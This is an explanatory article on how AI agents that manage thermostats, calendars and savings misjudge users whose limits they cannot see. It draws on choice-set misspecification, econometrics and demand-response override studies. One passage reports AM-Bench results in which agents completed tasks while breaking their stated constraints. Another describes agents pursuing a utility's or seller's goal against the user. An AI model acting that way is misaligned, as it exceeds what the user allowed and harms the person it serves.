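# How AI agents should act when users have constraints the agent cannot observe

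## What an unseen constraint is

An AI agent is a program that acts for a person, for example by setting a thermostat, booking an appointment or moving money between accounts. To do this well, it needs information about what the person wants and what the person can do. It often has plenty of data on the person's wishes but almost none on their limits. For example, electricity meter readings look the same for a household that cannot switch off its cooling on a hot afternoon because someone there is ill and a household that would simply prefer to keep it on.

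A constraint is a limit on what a person can do at all, or can do without consequences they would not accept. An unseen constraint is one that affects the outcome of an agent's action but is missing from the information the agent has. The person usually knows the limit well, and their family, employer and bank may know it too.

### A nurse who works nights

Suppose a nurse works night shifts at a hospital and sleeps from about nine in the morning to five in the afternoon. An agent controls his home's cooling, his calendar, and the transfers from his current account to his savings, but nobody has told it about the shifts.

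His electricity tariff uses time-of-use pricing, which means higher prices in set hours of high demand and lower prices in others. The dear hours run from noon to six, so the agent lets the house warm up through the afternoon and cools it at night. The nurse tries to sleep in a hot bedroom, which reaches its most comfortable temperature while he is on the ward. Sensors may even confirm the agent in its error. Google's help pages for its Nest devices describe a home switching from Away to Home when a device senses activity, and a man asleep in a dark room produces very little. (A phone on the bedside table would be a better clue.)

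The nurse's calendar looks empty on weekdays between nine and five, so the agent accepts a dentist's appointment at one in the afternoon, when the nurse, who works nights, is usually asleep.

A user's current account holds $900 after payday, and his recent spending has been steady. The agent moves $400 into savings. The next day his professional registration fee and a garage bill, $600 in total, fall due, and the account goes into overdraft.

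A careful assistant would do all of this for someone who works days and has no large bills coming. The agent is also right that the nurse wants a lower bill, a dental check-up and some savings.

### The error is in the set of plans

Let F be the set of plans the person can carry out, A the set of plans the agent treats as feasible, and u(p) how well a plan p serves the person's goal. The best plan is the one in F with the highest u, but the agent picks the one in A with the highest u. If A and F differ, the agent can pick the wrong plan even when it knows u exactly.

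Suppose the nurse states his full goal, which is the lowest possible bill with the bedroom below 24 °C while he sleeps. Leaving the cooling alone would save nothing, letting the house warm in the afternoon would save $40 a month, and letting it warm at night would save $15. The agent has no record of his shifts, so it assumes he sleeps at night. A therefore contains "leave it alone" and "warm in the afternoon", while F contains "leave it alone" and "warm at night". The agent picks "warm in the afternoon" and forecasts a saving of $40. It should have picked "warm at night", but it never compares that plan with the others because the plan is not in A.

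A set can therefore be too wide or too narrow, and here it is both. A set that is too wide produces plans that fail, which the person at least notices, while one that is too narrow excludes good options without the person noticing. The agent cannot tell from its own forecast that its set is too wide. If A contains everything in F plus some impossible plans, the best score in A is never lower than the best score in F, so the mistaken plan always looks at least as good as the right one.

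A designer can write any constraint into the goal as an enormous penalty, so mathematically the agent's error can be treated as an error about the goal. In practice, though, it has to be fixed differently. If the nurse restates his goal more forcefully and adds that sleep matters far more to him than money, the agent will cool the bedroom harder at night. It lacks a fact about his life, and no amount of detail about his priorities will supply it.

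Social scientists have long used a similar two-part explanation of action. The theorist Jon Elster (1989), in *Desires and Opportunities*, described an action as the result of two filters. Physical, economic, legal and psychological constraints first reduce the conceivable actions to an opportunity set, and a mechanism, typically rational choice, then picks one action from that set. Work on robots that learn from people uses the term "choice set" for the options a person had when they acted. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, found that an agent that assumes the wrong choice set can infer the opposite of what the person values.

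There is experimental evidence that an agent can violate a user's constraints even when the goal is clear. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied underspecified requests, which leave out information needed to carry them out as the user intends. It started with 48 fully specified computer tasks and created versions in which the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. It tested five language models in four harnesses (the software that feeds a model its context and handles its tool calls), for 20,160 runs in all, and scored completion (whether the agent finished the task) separately from compliance (whether it respected the task's constraints). When the goal was ambiguous or missing, completion fell by 57.2 percentage points. When the constraints were ambiguous or missing, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance fell by 73.0.

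The agents completed the tasks but broke the rules. The drop may not be the same size in daily life, because the designers had placed forbidden tools within the agents' reach and the scoring counted breaches of rules that some versions never mentioned. The rules also covered things like protected files and credentials rather than personal needs such as sleep. But the pattern matches what the formula predicts, and it means that completing a task is poor evidence that the result falls within the user's constraints.

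### Constraints, preferences and costs

A constraint determines which options a person has, and a preference ranks them. The nurse prefers 21 °C to 23 °C but would accept 23 °C for a small discount. A discount would not make 29 °C an option, because he cannot sleep at that temperature.

Some plans are possible but burdensome, which is why the definition of a constraint mentions a burden the person would not accept. The nurse could wake at one in the afternoon, but he won't do it for a routine check-up, so that slot is closed to him. He will set an alarm to see a specialist he has waited six months for. An agent that records him as "unavailable before five" will therefore also be wrong sometimes.

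In *Constraints*, Elster (2015) divided what makes an action possible into opportunities, which are external to the person, and abilities, which are internal. A person who does not act may lack the desire, the opportunity or the ability, and the inaction looks the same from outside in each case. An agent that sees only that a user declined an offer has no basis for assuming the user didn't want it.

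Limits also differ in how strictly they bind. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines hard constraints as conditions that an outcome must satisfy, and soft constraints as guidance that admits exceptions or gives way to other considerations. The paper has institutions such as schools and audit offices in view, but the distinction also applies to personal life. The nurse's overdraft limit is hard if his bank refuses payments beyond it. His eight hours of sleep are a soft constraint because he can lose an hour for a good reason, though not every day.

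*InferPriv* (2026), a paper on privacy leaks in AI assistants, uses a stricter working definition in its instructions to a model that extracts hard constraints from a user's stored memories. The constraint must rule out some plan that another person might make for the user, and it must be possible to check objectively whether a plan satisfies it. The memories must also support the constraint directly, so the model may not infer a restriction from a medical condition, for example. This last requirement stops the model from inventing limits, but it also means the model misses every limit that nobody wrote down.

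Constraints also differ in how long they last. A contract for night work lasts for years, a fever for days, and a bill due tomorrow stops mattering the day after. Xu and colleagues separate constraints known before a task begins from those that arise or change while it runs. For an agent with a memory, a lasting constraint is worth storing, but it may remain in memory after its cause is gone. If the nurse moves to day shifts, an agent that still keeps his mornings free is planning around a constraint that no longer exists.

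### Where constraints come from

The economist Amartya Sen gave the standard account of why people with the same resources can do different things with them. *The Capability Approach* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011) uses the example of a bicycle. How much mobility someone gets from it depends on their body, whether they learned to ride, whether social norms let them ride, and whether there are decent roads. Sen calls these conditions conversion factors, and they are usually sorted into personal, social and environmental ones. In *HearsayBench*, Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) used the same categories to label 400 invented requests in which people in severe circumstances ask for help. They put 341 under social and institutional factors and only 12 under personal ones, but they worked from human rights reports, so the proportions reflect those sources rather than the general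 population.

For an agent that plans somebody's week, a finer sorting by source is more useful.

- Money: a commuter with $60 until Friday cannot buy the annual pass that would save $200 over the year.
- Time: the nurse cannot take a call at noon.
- Body and health: someone whose illness makes heat dangerous cannot let the house warm up.
- Other people: a single parent can take a job with long hours or look after the children at home, and cannot do both.
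- Equipment: a voter without a car or any other transport cannot reach a polling station 200 kilometres away.
- Rules and permissions: a doctoral student in the United States on a single-entry visa, whose country is under a travel ban, cannot fly home to bury her father and come back to finish her degree.

The voter and the single parent come from the encyclopedia article, and the student comes from HearsayBench. The parent can take either option but not both, so an agent that checks actions one at a time will approve both. The set F therefore has to consist of whole plans. The nurse could manage a one o'clock appointment on a day when he has the following night off, and he could spare $400 in a month without a registration fee.

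### Why the agent does not see them

Requirements engineers, who work out what software must do, met this problem long before language models. *Unknown knowns* (2011), a conference panel abstract, describes knowledge that a customer has but an analyst never gets. The customer may withhold it on purpose, not see its value, be unable to put it into words, or not realize they have it. There are four reasons a personal agent may not learn of a user's constraint.

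Often a constraint is unseen because nobody asked about it. The set-up screen had a field for preferred temperature but no question about sleep. A clarifying question, which an agent asks to settle something the request left open, would have revealed the constraint immediately. Whether the question is worth the interruption depends on the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning something before deciding rather than deciding now. Sometimes the agent can find the constraint by looking instead of asking. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) presents 205 scenarios in which the unstated requirement was discoverable in a simulated environment modelled on phone functions. For example, a user who asks for Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment would still want emergency contacts to get through. In February 2026, the best of 16 models met every requirement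 in 48.3 percent of the scenarios. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter discarded any scenario that all the leading models passed, so the score reflects deliberately hard cases, and stronger models have appeared since.

The user may also have left the constraint out because it seemed obvious. Iranmanesh and colleagues explain this with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, by which speakers give only as much information as the listener needs. People leave out what they assume is shared, and that often includes the ordinary conditions of their own lives. The nurse's colleagues all know when he sleeps, so he may forget that the thermostat doesn't have that information.

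Some users would rather keep a constraint private. Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, surveyed 4,510 American adults in two online samples. In the sample with younger participants, 81.1 percent had at some time avoided telling a clinician something medically relevant, compared with 61.4 percent in the older sample. The most common reason was fear of being judged or lectured. In roughly a third of cases people did not want the information in their medical record, and in a similar share they had not thought it mattered. People in worse health were more likely to have withheld something. The samples were not random and the questions covered a whole lifetime, so the results don't show how often patients withhold information at a given visit. Still, users have less reason to be open with an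 app that runs the air conditioning than patients have to be open with a clinician.

Finally, the user may not have noticed the constraint. Howard, Hardisty and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Neutralizing the Expense Prediction Bias*, had 187 members of a Canadian credit union predict their spending for the coming month. The predictions fell short of reported spending by $416.77, or 15.5 percent, because people thought of their typical expenses but not irregular ones. When the researchers asked some of them for three reasons why the next week might be unusual, the shortfall for that week disappeared. People therefore already knew much of what they needed but had not thought of it, which is how the nurse forgot his registration fee. In other cases the user never knew about the constraint. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026), on customer-service agents, uses "constraint" for rules that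 the agent can look up and the customer probably does not know, such as the conditions for returning an order.

These reasons limit what a test can establish. Many tests use a user simulator, a program, usually a language model, that plays the user. A simulator that has the constraint in its instructions and reveals it when asked is a reasonable model of a user whom nobody asked, but a poor model of one who is embarrassed or has forgotten.

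An agent may infer a constraint and still fail to plan around it. The messages in HearsayBench hint at the writer's situation without stating it. A language-model judge scored replies from 15 models on a scale of 1 to 5, rating separately whether the model had inferred the situation and whether the writer could act on the advice. Every model scored lower on the advice, by 0.81 points on average. The gap was small for the strongest model, GPT-6.1-Sol (4.41 for inference and 4.17 for advice), and larger for GPT-5.5 (3.72 and 2.75). In the notation above, the weaker models could often describe F but still chose from A.

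### Whose goal the agent serves

So far u has been the nurse's own goal, but in practice it may be someone else's. To relieve the grid, electric utilities run demand response programmes, which change when or how much electricity customers use. In one form, direct load control, the utility or its contractor adjusts the customer's device remotely. Suppose it raises the nurse's thermostat setting at three in the afternoon. The load on the grid falls whether or not he can sleep, so by the utility's measure the plan has worked. His lost sleep enters the record only if he wakes up and manually reverses the change, which is called an override.

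An employer's scheduling agent succeeds when it fills the shift, but a wrong guess harms the worker who has a child to collect. A savings app may earn its seller money from deposits while the customer pays the overdraft fee. The app may not need an instruction to move the money. It can make the transfer the default, which is what happens when a person makes no active choice, or use a nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that steers people without removing options or changing prices much.

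*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that take the initiative, includes a partial safeguard in its definition by requiring the agent's objective to include a benefit that the user endorses or that belongs to a shared task. An agent may estimate that a user would agree, but Tang, Cao and colleagues count only consent that the system has verified as permission. By that standard, a nurse who sleeps through a notification has not given permission.

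Whether the agent has any reason to look for the constraint also depends on whose goal it serves. If it serves the nurse, it fails when it gives him a plan he cannot live with, so it has a reason to find out about his night shifts. If it serves only the utility's load target, learning about them may hinder it, because they are a reason to leave his thermostat alone.

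## How an agent misreads people whose options it cannot see

An agent that does serve the nurse's own goal still has to find out what that goal is, and much of what it knows comes from watching him. He turns the thermostat down, declines a lunchtime appointment, moves money back out of savings. Economists call the inference from such acts to wants revealed preference. Computer scientists have a close relative, inverse reinforcement learning, which *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) describes as recovering a reward function from data that an expert generates. (A reward function is a numerical score over outcomes that stands for what somebody wants.)

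Both rest on the reasoning that someone who chose one option when he could have had another wanted the first one more. The agent sees what he chose, but it usually has to assume what else he could have had.

### The choice formula and the update

People do not pick their best option every time, so the usual model makes them noisily rational: better options are more likely, but none is certain. Let C be the choice set, and let r(c, θ) be the value of option c to a person whose wants are θ. The probability that this person picks c is

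P(c | θ, C) = exp(β · r(c, θ)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′, θ)), where the sum runs over every option c′ in C.

The number β measures how closely the person sticks to their own interests. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they approach a perfect optimizer. The agent starts with a prior P(θ) over possible wants and, after seeing a choice, applies Bayes' rule:

P(θ | c, C) ∝ P(c | θ, C) · P(θ).

The choice set enters through the sum, which includes everything the person turned down, or everything the agent thinks they turned down.

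Suppose the agent initially thinks the nurse is equally likely to be thrifty or to care only about comfort. A thrifty man values a warm afternoon, which lowers his bill, 2 points more than a cool one, while a man who cares only about comfort values it 2 points less. Let β be 1. The nurse keeps his bedroom cool. If both options were open to him, he would do this with probability 1/(1 + e²), or 12 percent, if he were thrifty, and 88 percent if he cared only about comfort. The agent therefore lowers its estimate that he is thrifty from 50 percent to 12 percent.

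But he sleeps in the afternoon and cannot do so in the heat, so keeping the room cool was the only option in his choice set. Thrifty or not, he would have kept it cool with probability 1, and the agent's estimate that he is thrifty should have stayed at 50 percent. The error grows with repetition. After ten such afternoons, the mistaken agent puts the odds that he is thrifty at about one in 485 million, while an agent that knows his true choice set still puts them at even.

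### When the assumed choice set is wrong

Freedman and colleagues introduce the problem with a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing that the same shop sells a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Nothing physical kept the shopper from buying the cheaper pack, but the formula treats an option someone overlooked the same as one they could not afford, because neither belongs in the sum.

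They call the general fault choice set misspecification. Write H for the options the human really had and R for the options the robot assumes. If the human picks something outside R, the robot has seen an event it held to be impossible, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that it revert to some safe policy. The harder cases are those where the choice lies in both sets and nothing looks odd. They sort these by how R and H overlap and by whether the human had access to the best option in the two sets combined. (The letters in the class codes are unrelated to the set A above.)

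| Class | Assumed options R against real options H | Did the human have the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | R lacks some of H and adds nothing | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | R has all of H and more | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Each has options the other lacks | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | R has all of H and more | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Each has options the other lacks | No | 2.059 |

B1 cannot occur, because a robot that assumes only options the human had cannot be assuming a better one that the human lacked.

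The regret figures come from simulations in four gridworlds, each a board of 20 by 20 squares. A robot has 35 steps to travel from the upper left corner to a goal at the lower right, and the squares hold varying amounts of lava. The true reward function combines lava, the goal and a constant cost for every step, but the robot is given only the goal's weight. For each class, Freedman and colleagues generated six random pairs of choice sets per board. A simulated human demonstrated the best route in H, and the robot inferred the missing weights twice, once using H and once using R. Regret is how much less true reward the robot then earns with R than with H. It can be negative because a wrong assumption sometimes happens to bring the robot's estimate closer to the true reward function.

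Median regret was zero in every class, so the misreading often did not change the robot's route. B3's mean regret is about nine times B2's because of a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. In one B3 example, both routes open to the human were poor, and the human chose the one with slightly less lava. R contained that route and several shorter ones with less lava, but not the other poor route. The human's choice was the longest route in R and had the most lava, so the robot inferred that the human liked both length and lava. In B2, the robot also knows about the worse route that the human rejected, which tempers the inference.

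That protection requires H to contain at least two options, a condition that Freedman and colleagues state in passing. The condition matters here because the nurse can tolerate only one bedroom temperature. His case falls in class B2, but that temperature is the worst option in the agent's set for a thrifty man, so the agent updates directly away from the truth, as in B3.

Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that the random pairs do not resemble anybody's real limits, so they added a fifth gridworld with a more human bias. Here the person considers only routes that end at the goal, because in ordinary speech a goal is where one stops. The robot treats the goal as one feature among several, and R includes a route that avoids the lava but ends elsewhere. When the person demonstrates a long route through lava to the goal, the robot infers that they rejected the lava-free one. The regret was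 0.666, although the person's options and R differed in only one kind of route.

### Why the errors do not cancel

Freedman and colleagues prove that overestimates and underestimates of people's options average out to zero expected regret under three conditions. The pair of sets must come from a symmetric distribution, so that "real set X, assumed set Y" is exactly as likely as "real set Y, assumed set X". The human must make the same choice from either set. The robot must follow the update above and then maximize expected reward under the resulting belief. Swapping the sets while keeping the choice fixed reverses the sign of the regret, and each pair is as likely as its mirror image, so the two cancel. This is why the A1 and A2 figures in the table are equal and opposite.

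An agent breaks the first condition if it starts from a list of everything a typical household can do and never removes anything. It credits people with too many options all the time and never with too few, so its errors don't cancel out. Constrained users also break the second condition. For example, a thrifty nurse would choose the warm afternoon from the agent's list, but it isn't one of the options he actually has.

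Freedman and colleagues tentatively suggest erring towards assuming a large choice set, because this makes A2 more likely and B3 less so. The advice looks harmless for users who can reach their best option, since the error in A2 made almost no difference on average. But when users cannot reach that option, a larger assumed set leads to B2 at best, so the people with the tightest limits benefit least. The gridworld results can only rank the kinds of error and do not estimate the harm in real homes.

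### What silence tells an agent

Much of what an agent observes is inaction. When a utility raises a thermostat setting and the household does not override the change, an agent may mistake this for consent, or at least for evidence that nobody minded.

In an example with invented but plausible rates, 200 of 1,000 households have a constraint that makes the change harmful, and 30 percent of them override the change. The other 800 are flexible, and 5 percent of them override it anyway. After one event, 140 constrained and 760 flexible households have stayed silent. The chance that a silent household is constrained is therefore 140 in 900, or about 16 percent, down from 20 percent before the event. An override is far more informative, because 60 of the 100 households that override are constrained, which raises the chance to 60 percent.

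What ten silent events mean depends on whether the same people stay silent each time.

| Assumption about who overrides | Chance of a constraint after 1 silent event | After 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Every household decides afresh each time | 16% | 1% |
| Each constrained household always or never overrides; flexible ones decide afresh | 16% | 23% |
| Every household always or never overrides | 16% | 16% |
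| Every constrained household objects | 0% | 0% |

In the second row, the 140 silent constrained households are still silent after ten events, while random overrides have cut the number of silent flexible ones from 800 to about 479. From the seventh event on, a household that has stayed silent is more likely to be constrained than it was at the start. Someone who sleeps through every notification will never override, while someone awake at home with no pressing need may well adjust the dial at some point. The first three rows have the same average override rates for a single event, so an agent that knows only those averages cannot tell which row it is in.

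The last row describes an agent that assumes every constrained user will object. After a single silence, it becomes certain that the user is unconstrained, and no later evidence can change that, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero. The agent is again wrong about which options the person had. Silence is a choice only if the person could have used the override, and the sleeping nurse could not. People also leave defaults in place for reasons unrelated to whether the defaults suit them.

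### A limit and a taste can leave the same trace

An unknown quantity is identifiable if different values of it would produce different data. A user's constraints and preferences often aren't identifiable, because different combinations of them can produce the same behavior. Recording more of that behavior doesn't help the agent tell them apart.

Bhattacharya and Martin (2026), in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, study consumers who each choose from a fixed subset of the products on sale. For every such model, they construct another in which everyone considers every product, but each consumer's utility from the products they previously didn't consider is so low that they never buy them. The two models produce the same demand across the relevant prices and incomes, so a larger sample of purchases cannot distinguish them.

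This does no harm for some purposes. Bhattacharya and Martin also prove that both twins give the same amount of money needed to compensate each consumer for a change in prices. A utility that knew how households' choices of tariff respond to prices and incomes could work out what a price rise costs them without knowing which tariffs each could really use. The result holds only if choice sets stay the same when prices change. If they shrink as prices rise, the analyst can get only upper and lower bounds on the distribution of compensation from demand, and also needs a limit on how many people's sets changed. These results are little help to an agent that picks a plan on the user's behalf, because it makes the choice itself and so has to know the user's limits.

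Econometricians have known for half a century that data on people's choices often omit the options they had. Charles Manski observed in 1977 that existing methods required data on these options, called the choice set, while surveys often recorded only the person and what the person chose (quoted in Azrieli and Rehbeck, 2025, *Marginal stochastic choice*). Later methods differ mainly in what they assume in place of the missing data.

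*Incorporating random constraints in discrete models of choice set generation* (Swait and Ben-Akiva, 1987) treats the choice set, the options a person chooses from, as the product of random constraints. Models of this kind calculate the probability of a choice by taking its probability within each possible choice set, weighting it by the probability of that set, and adding the results. The analyst has to assume how the sets form, and their number doubles with each added option, so fourteen options allow 16,384 sets.

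Researchers can assume much less if they accept a vaguer answer. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2019) assumes only a minimum size for the choice set and a standard form for people's utilities. If there are five options and everyone has at least two of them, a person's choice shows only that it is not their worst of the five. Across many people, this still narrows the range of preferences that fit the data. The paper applies the method to car insurance deductibles, the part of a claim that the household pays itself. The choices of more than three in four households could be explained only if their choice sets were limited. A household might rule out a low deductible because it cannot afford the premium, or a high one because it could not pay the deductible after a crash. Earlier studies had reported levels of risk aversion that seemed implausibly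 high. With limited choice sets, low risk aversion was enough to explain the data, so a shortage of money may account for some of the apparent risk aversion.

Agarwal and Somaini (2025), in *Demand Analysis under Latent Choice Constraints*, prove that without further restrictions, an analyst needs two outside influences to separate preferences from constraints: one that changes only what people want and one that changes only what they can have. They study kidney dialysis in California, where clinics may turn new patients away. Distance from home affects which clinic a patient wants but, by assumption, not whether the clinic accepts them. An unusually high caseload on the day affects acceptance but not the patient's taste. Using both, Agarwal and Somaini estimated that patients had a 59.1 percent chance of acceptance at their first-choice clinic. In a model that ignored refusals, the largest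 clinics appeared the most desirable, and the effects of hidden limits appeared as unusually varied tastes. Adding caseload to the utility function as something patients dislike did little to fix the bias. This resembles writing a constraint into the goal as a penalty, and it misrepresents the patient's preferences because a full clinic has not become less attractive to the patient it turns away.

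For the nurse, a change in the electricity price would correspond to distance, and a change of roster would correspond to caseload. The agent would need to see the roster, but it can't.

Abaluck and Adams (2017), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, estimate how often people considered each option without separate data on choice sets. If people consider everything, the effect of A's price on demand for B should equal the effect of B's price on demand for A. When a price change also changes what people notice, the two effects differ, and Abaluck and Adams use the size of the difference to make their estimate. The method worked in a laboratory experiment. But Bhattacharya and Martin give an example in which everybody considers everything and the effects still differ, because the value of an extra dollar differs between products. The effects can also be equal when choice sets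 are limited but fixed, so the test could classify a user limited by a fixed work schedule as fully flexible.

### Learning constraints from demonstrations

Inverse constraint learning uses the same choice formula as inverse reinforcement learning, but solves for the choice set given the reward, rather than the reward given the choice set.

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) describes how an agent that knows the reward R(ξ) of every route ξ can infer people's constraints from demonstrations. Under a set of constraints C, a permitted route has probability exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C), where Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all permitted routes, and a forbidden route has probability zero. Forbidding routes that nobody took makes Z(C) smaller and the observed routes more probable. The best single constraint is therefore the one that rules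 out the most probability without ruling out any observed route. This means the agent looks for high-reward routes that never appear in the demonstrations.

Taken literally, this would forbid everything nobody happened to demonstrate. Scobee and Sastry prevent that by adding simple constraints one at a time and stopping when the next one barely improves the fit. They tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked across a floor with an obstacle in it, and derived the reward from earlier walks across the same floor when it was empty. The method detected the central obstacle, but it missed some of the blocked squares and marked three free squares as blocked. In a separate simulation, it failed to find a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal lay to the right and hardly anyone would have moved that way even without the ban. An agent cannot infer a limit from a person's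 behavior if the limit has never affected that behavior, and it will run into the limit only when the person's plans change.

The assumptions are hard to meet in a household. The agent must know the reward, and no demonstration may break the constraint. The nurse's records from before he started working nights could serve as the empty floor, if the agent has them and his tastes have not changed since. If he let the room warm up on even one afternoon and slept badly, the method could not learn the limit at all.

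Later work has kept most of this structure. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from Scobee and Sastry's likelihood. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that methods of this type generally treat rewards as observable because different combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same demonstrations. Even with the reward fixed, several sets of constraints may fit, so *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes the aim as finding the smallest set that makes the demonstrations most likely. Preferring small sets is a reasonable way to avoid inferring constraints that don't exist, but it biases the agent towards assuming that people have few constraints.

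Some newer methods use varied data to distinguish constraints from preferences. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses several tasks, each with its own known reward. If a person avoids the same thing whatever they are trying to achieve, a constraint is a better explanation than a preference. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) drops the assumption of a known, common reward and learns each demonstrator's preferences together with the constraints, but it assumes that all demonstrators share the same constraints. That assumption suits drivers on one road, but most of a personal agent's users share the goal of a lower bill and differ in what they can do to reach it.

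### Changing the options, or asking

More data helps when it comes from different choice sets. If the nurse declines ten appointments at one o'clock, an eleventh refusal adds little. If he accepts the first one offered at six, the agent learns that the hour was the obstacle and not the dentist. Large incentives can also separate the two explanations. Bhattacharya and Martin note that if a subsidy is big enough to win over almost anyone able to take an option, the share of people who still refuse indicates how many did not have that option.

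The agent must not use its own guesses about users to decide which options to show them. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (Wang, 2026) describes a food-delivery platform in a city where half the users prefer sushi and half prefer pizza. The platform adds an expensive sushi restaurant that nobody orders from, and shows it to 90 percent of the sushi lovers and 10 percent of the pizza lovers. The original sushi restaurant gets 10 percent of orders from users who see two restaurants and 90 percent from users who see three. Adding the new restaurant appears to have greatly increased orders from the original one, although no user's choice changed. Wang proves that this kind of sorting can make any pattern of choices consistent with perfectly rational users. Similarly, if a scheduling agent offers evening slots only to people it has classed as evening people, nobody else can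 book them, so the bookings will appear to confirm its classification. The agent could avoid this by occasionally offering slots at random.

Random offers do little harm when an agent is booking dentist's appointments, but they are a bad idea for cooling, because testing whether a household can stand a hot afternoon means giving it one. Asking avoids that risk and can still distinguish a constraint from a preference, though the wording of the question matters. According to *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026), the alternatives that people say they considered are probably only indicators of their preferences, so a nurse who is asked which slots he looked at may name the ones he likes. Assistance games, in which an agent is uncertain about a person's goal and tries to serve it, provide a formal basis for asking people what they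 want. Freedman and colleagues propose also asking about options, so that a robot that sees an implausible combination of choice set and behaviour checks with the human what the choices were.

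## Automated demand response and households that cannot shift their electricity use

Utilities that run thermostat programmes usually change the temperature first, then let customers undo the change and count how many do. Smart thermostats can log the setting, room temperature and air conditioner use every five minutes, so researchers know a good deal about how often people override but much less about why. The logs also don't show when someone wanted to override but could not.

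### What happens during an event

An event is a period of a few hours when the grid is short of power or power is expensive. Sarran, Gunay and colleagues (2021), in *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events*, examined summer events in North America that on average began around three in the afternoon and lasted three hours. A typical event goes like this:

1. The utility or its contractor sends a schedule to the thermostat's manufacturer, whose servers pass it on to each device. The customer may see a notice in an app or on the thermostat's screen.
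2. Some programmes first cool the house a few degrees below its usual temperature, so that it starts the event with something in reserve. This is called precooling.
3. The thermostat's target temperature, or setpoint, goes up by 1 to 4 °F (0.6 to 2.2 °C). The air conditioner stops until the room has warmed to the new target.
4. The customer either leaves the new target alone or overrides it, in which case the air conditioner starts again.
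5. The event ends, the old target returns, and air conditioners across the programme start cooling warm houses at about the same time. Engineers call this the rebound or snapback.

For *Beyond Automation* (2026), Bourg, Godinez and colleagues ran 54 such events in 63 California homes between February 2023 and July 2025. Fewer thermostats completed the event on days with precooling, and slightly more people overrode it, although earlier evaluations had credited precooling with keeping people comfortable and reducing overrides. Some residents said in interviews that they felt the heat more after the house had been cold. Those who overrode tended to set the thermostat about a degree lower than it had been before the event. Both the sample and the difference in overrides were small.

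Overrides strain the grid because an air conditioner that restarts in a warm house uses extra electricity to cool it back down. Craig and Vaishnav's *Quantifying the Impact of Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response Program* studied 403 thermostats in a 2019 programme run by Southern California Edison. Once an event had lasted 160 minutes, overrides had pushed the load above what it would have been without the programme. The main result became the title of the published version, *Participant Overrides Can Halve the Reliability Value of Direct Load Control Programs* (2023).

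A utility has good reason to want fewer overrides. It can get them by running milder events or by making it harder to override, and readers cannot tell from a falling override rate which it did.

### How often people override

Sarran and colleagues put the override rate at 12.9 percent across 6,389 thermostats in the summer of 2019. The programmes lost roughly the same share of their expected power reduction. *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* (2023) puts the override rate at 35 percent, using data that customers of the thermostat maker ecobee donate for research.

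Override rates vary between studies partly because the studies count different things. *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (Blonz, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) recorded overrides on about 5 percent of summer weekdays in Ontario, but 1,649 of its 2,133 households, or 77 percent, overrode at some point, so a company could accurately quote either figure.

The events differ too. Sarran and colleagues found that the override rate depended on outdoor temperature, event length, how often the household normally changed its settings, and its earlier experience with events. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data*, which covers about 5,000 enrolled American households, also links overrides to indoor temperature, housing type and past overrides. A programme that runs long events in a hot summer will therefore look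 worse than one that runs short events in a mild summer, even with the same customers.

The mix of customers also changes because, according to Bourg and colleagues, utilities remove participants who override often or save little. Suppose 100 of 1,000 households override half of all events and the other 900 override 5 percent. The programme's override rate is 9.5 percent. If the utility removes the 100, the rate drops to 5 percent, although nobody has become more flexible. Households with a lasting reason to keep cool are likely to be among those removed, so they will be missing from the next year's data.

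Other households are never recorded as overriding an event because they never take part in one. In the California trials, one brand of thermostat let users hold a temperature permanently, which stops the device from responding to events. Nearly all the thermostats that kept rejecting signals seemed to belong to people who operated them by hand. Bourg and colleagues attributed this mainly to unfamiliarity with the devices. But someone who must not get hot could use the same hold, and the log would record a rejected signal with no override.

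The 2023 ecobee study also sorts customers into "compliant users", who rarely override, and "non-compliant users", who often do. Its decision tree predicts a customer's class from their general habits before their first event, so that a utility can focus on the people most likely to comply. This approach makes sense for shedding load, but it is of little use to a personal agent because the classes do not separate constraints from preferences.

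### What a model without overrides leaves out

Planners often assume that people are comfortable as long as the temperature stays within a fixed band around their usual setting. Kaspar, Nweye and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of occupant thermostat preferences and override behavior on residential demand response*, tested how this assumption affects a forecast. They simulated ten houses in Quebec over three winter months. Since the load there comes from heating, each of the 25 demand response events lowered the setpoint by 2 °F (1.1 °C) for three or four hours.

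In one version of the simulation, residents accepted any temperature within 2 °C of the setpoint. In another, they could override, with a probability the researchers estimated from the thermostat records of 701 Quebec homes. Compared with a fixed schedule and no events, electricity use during event hours fell by 22 percent without overrides and by 17 percent with them.

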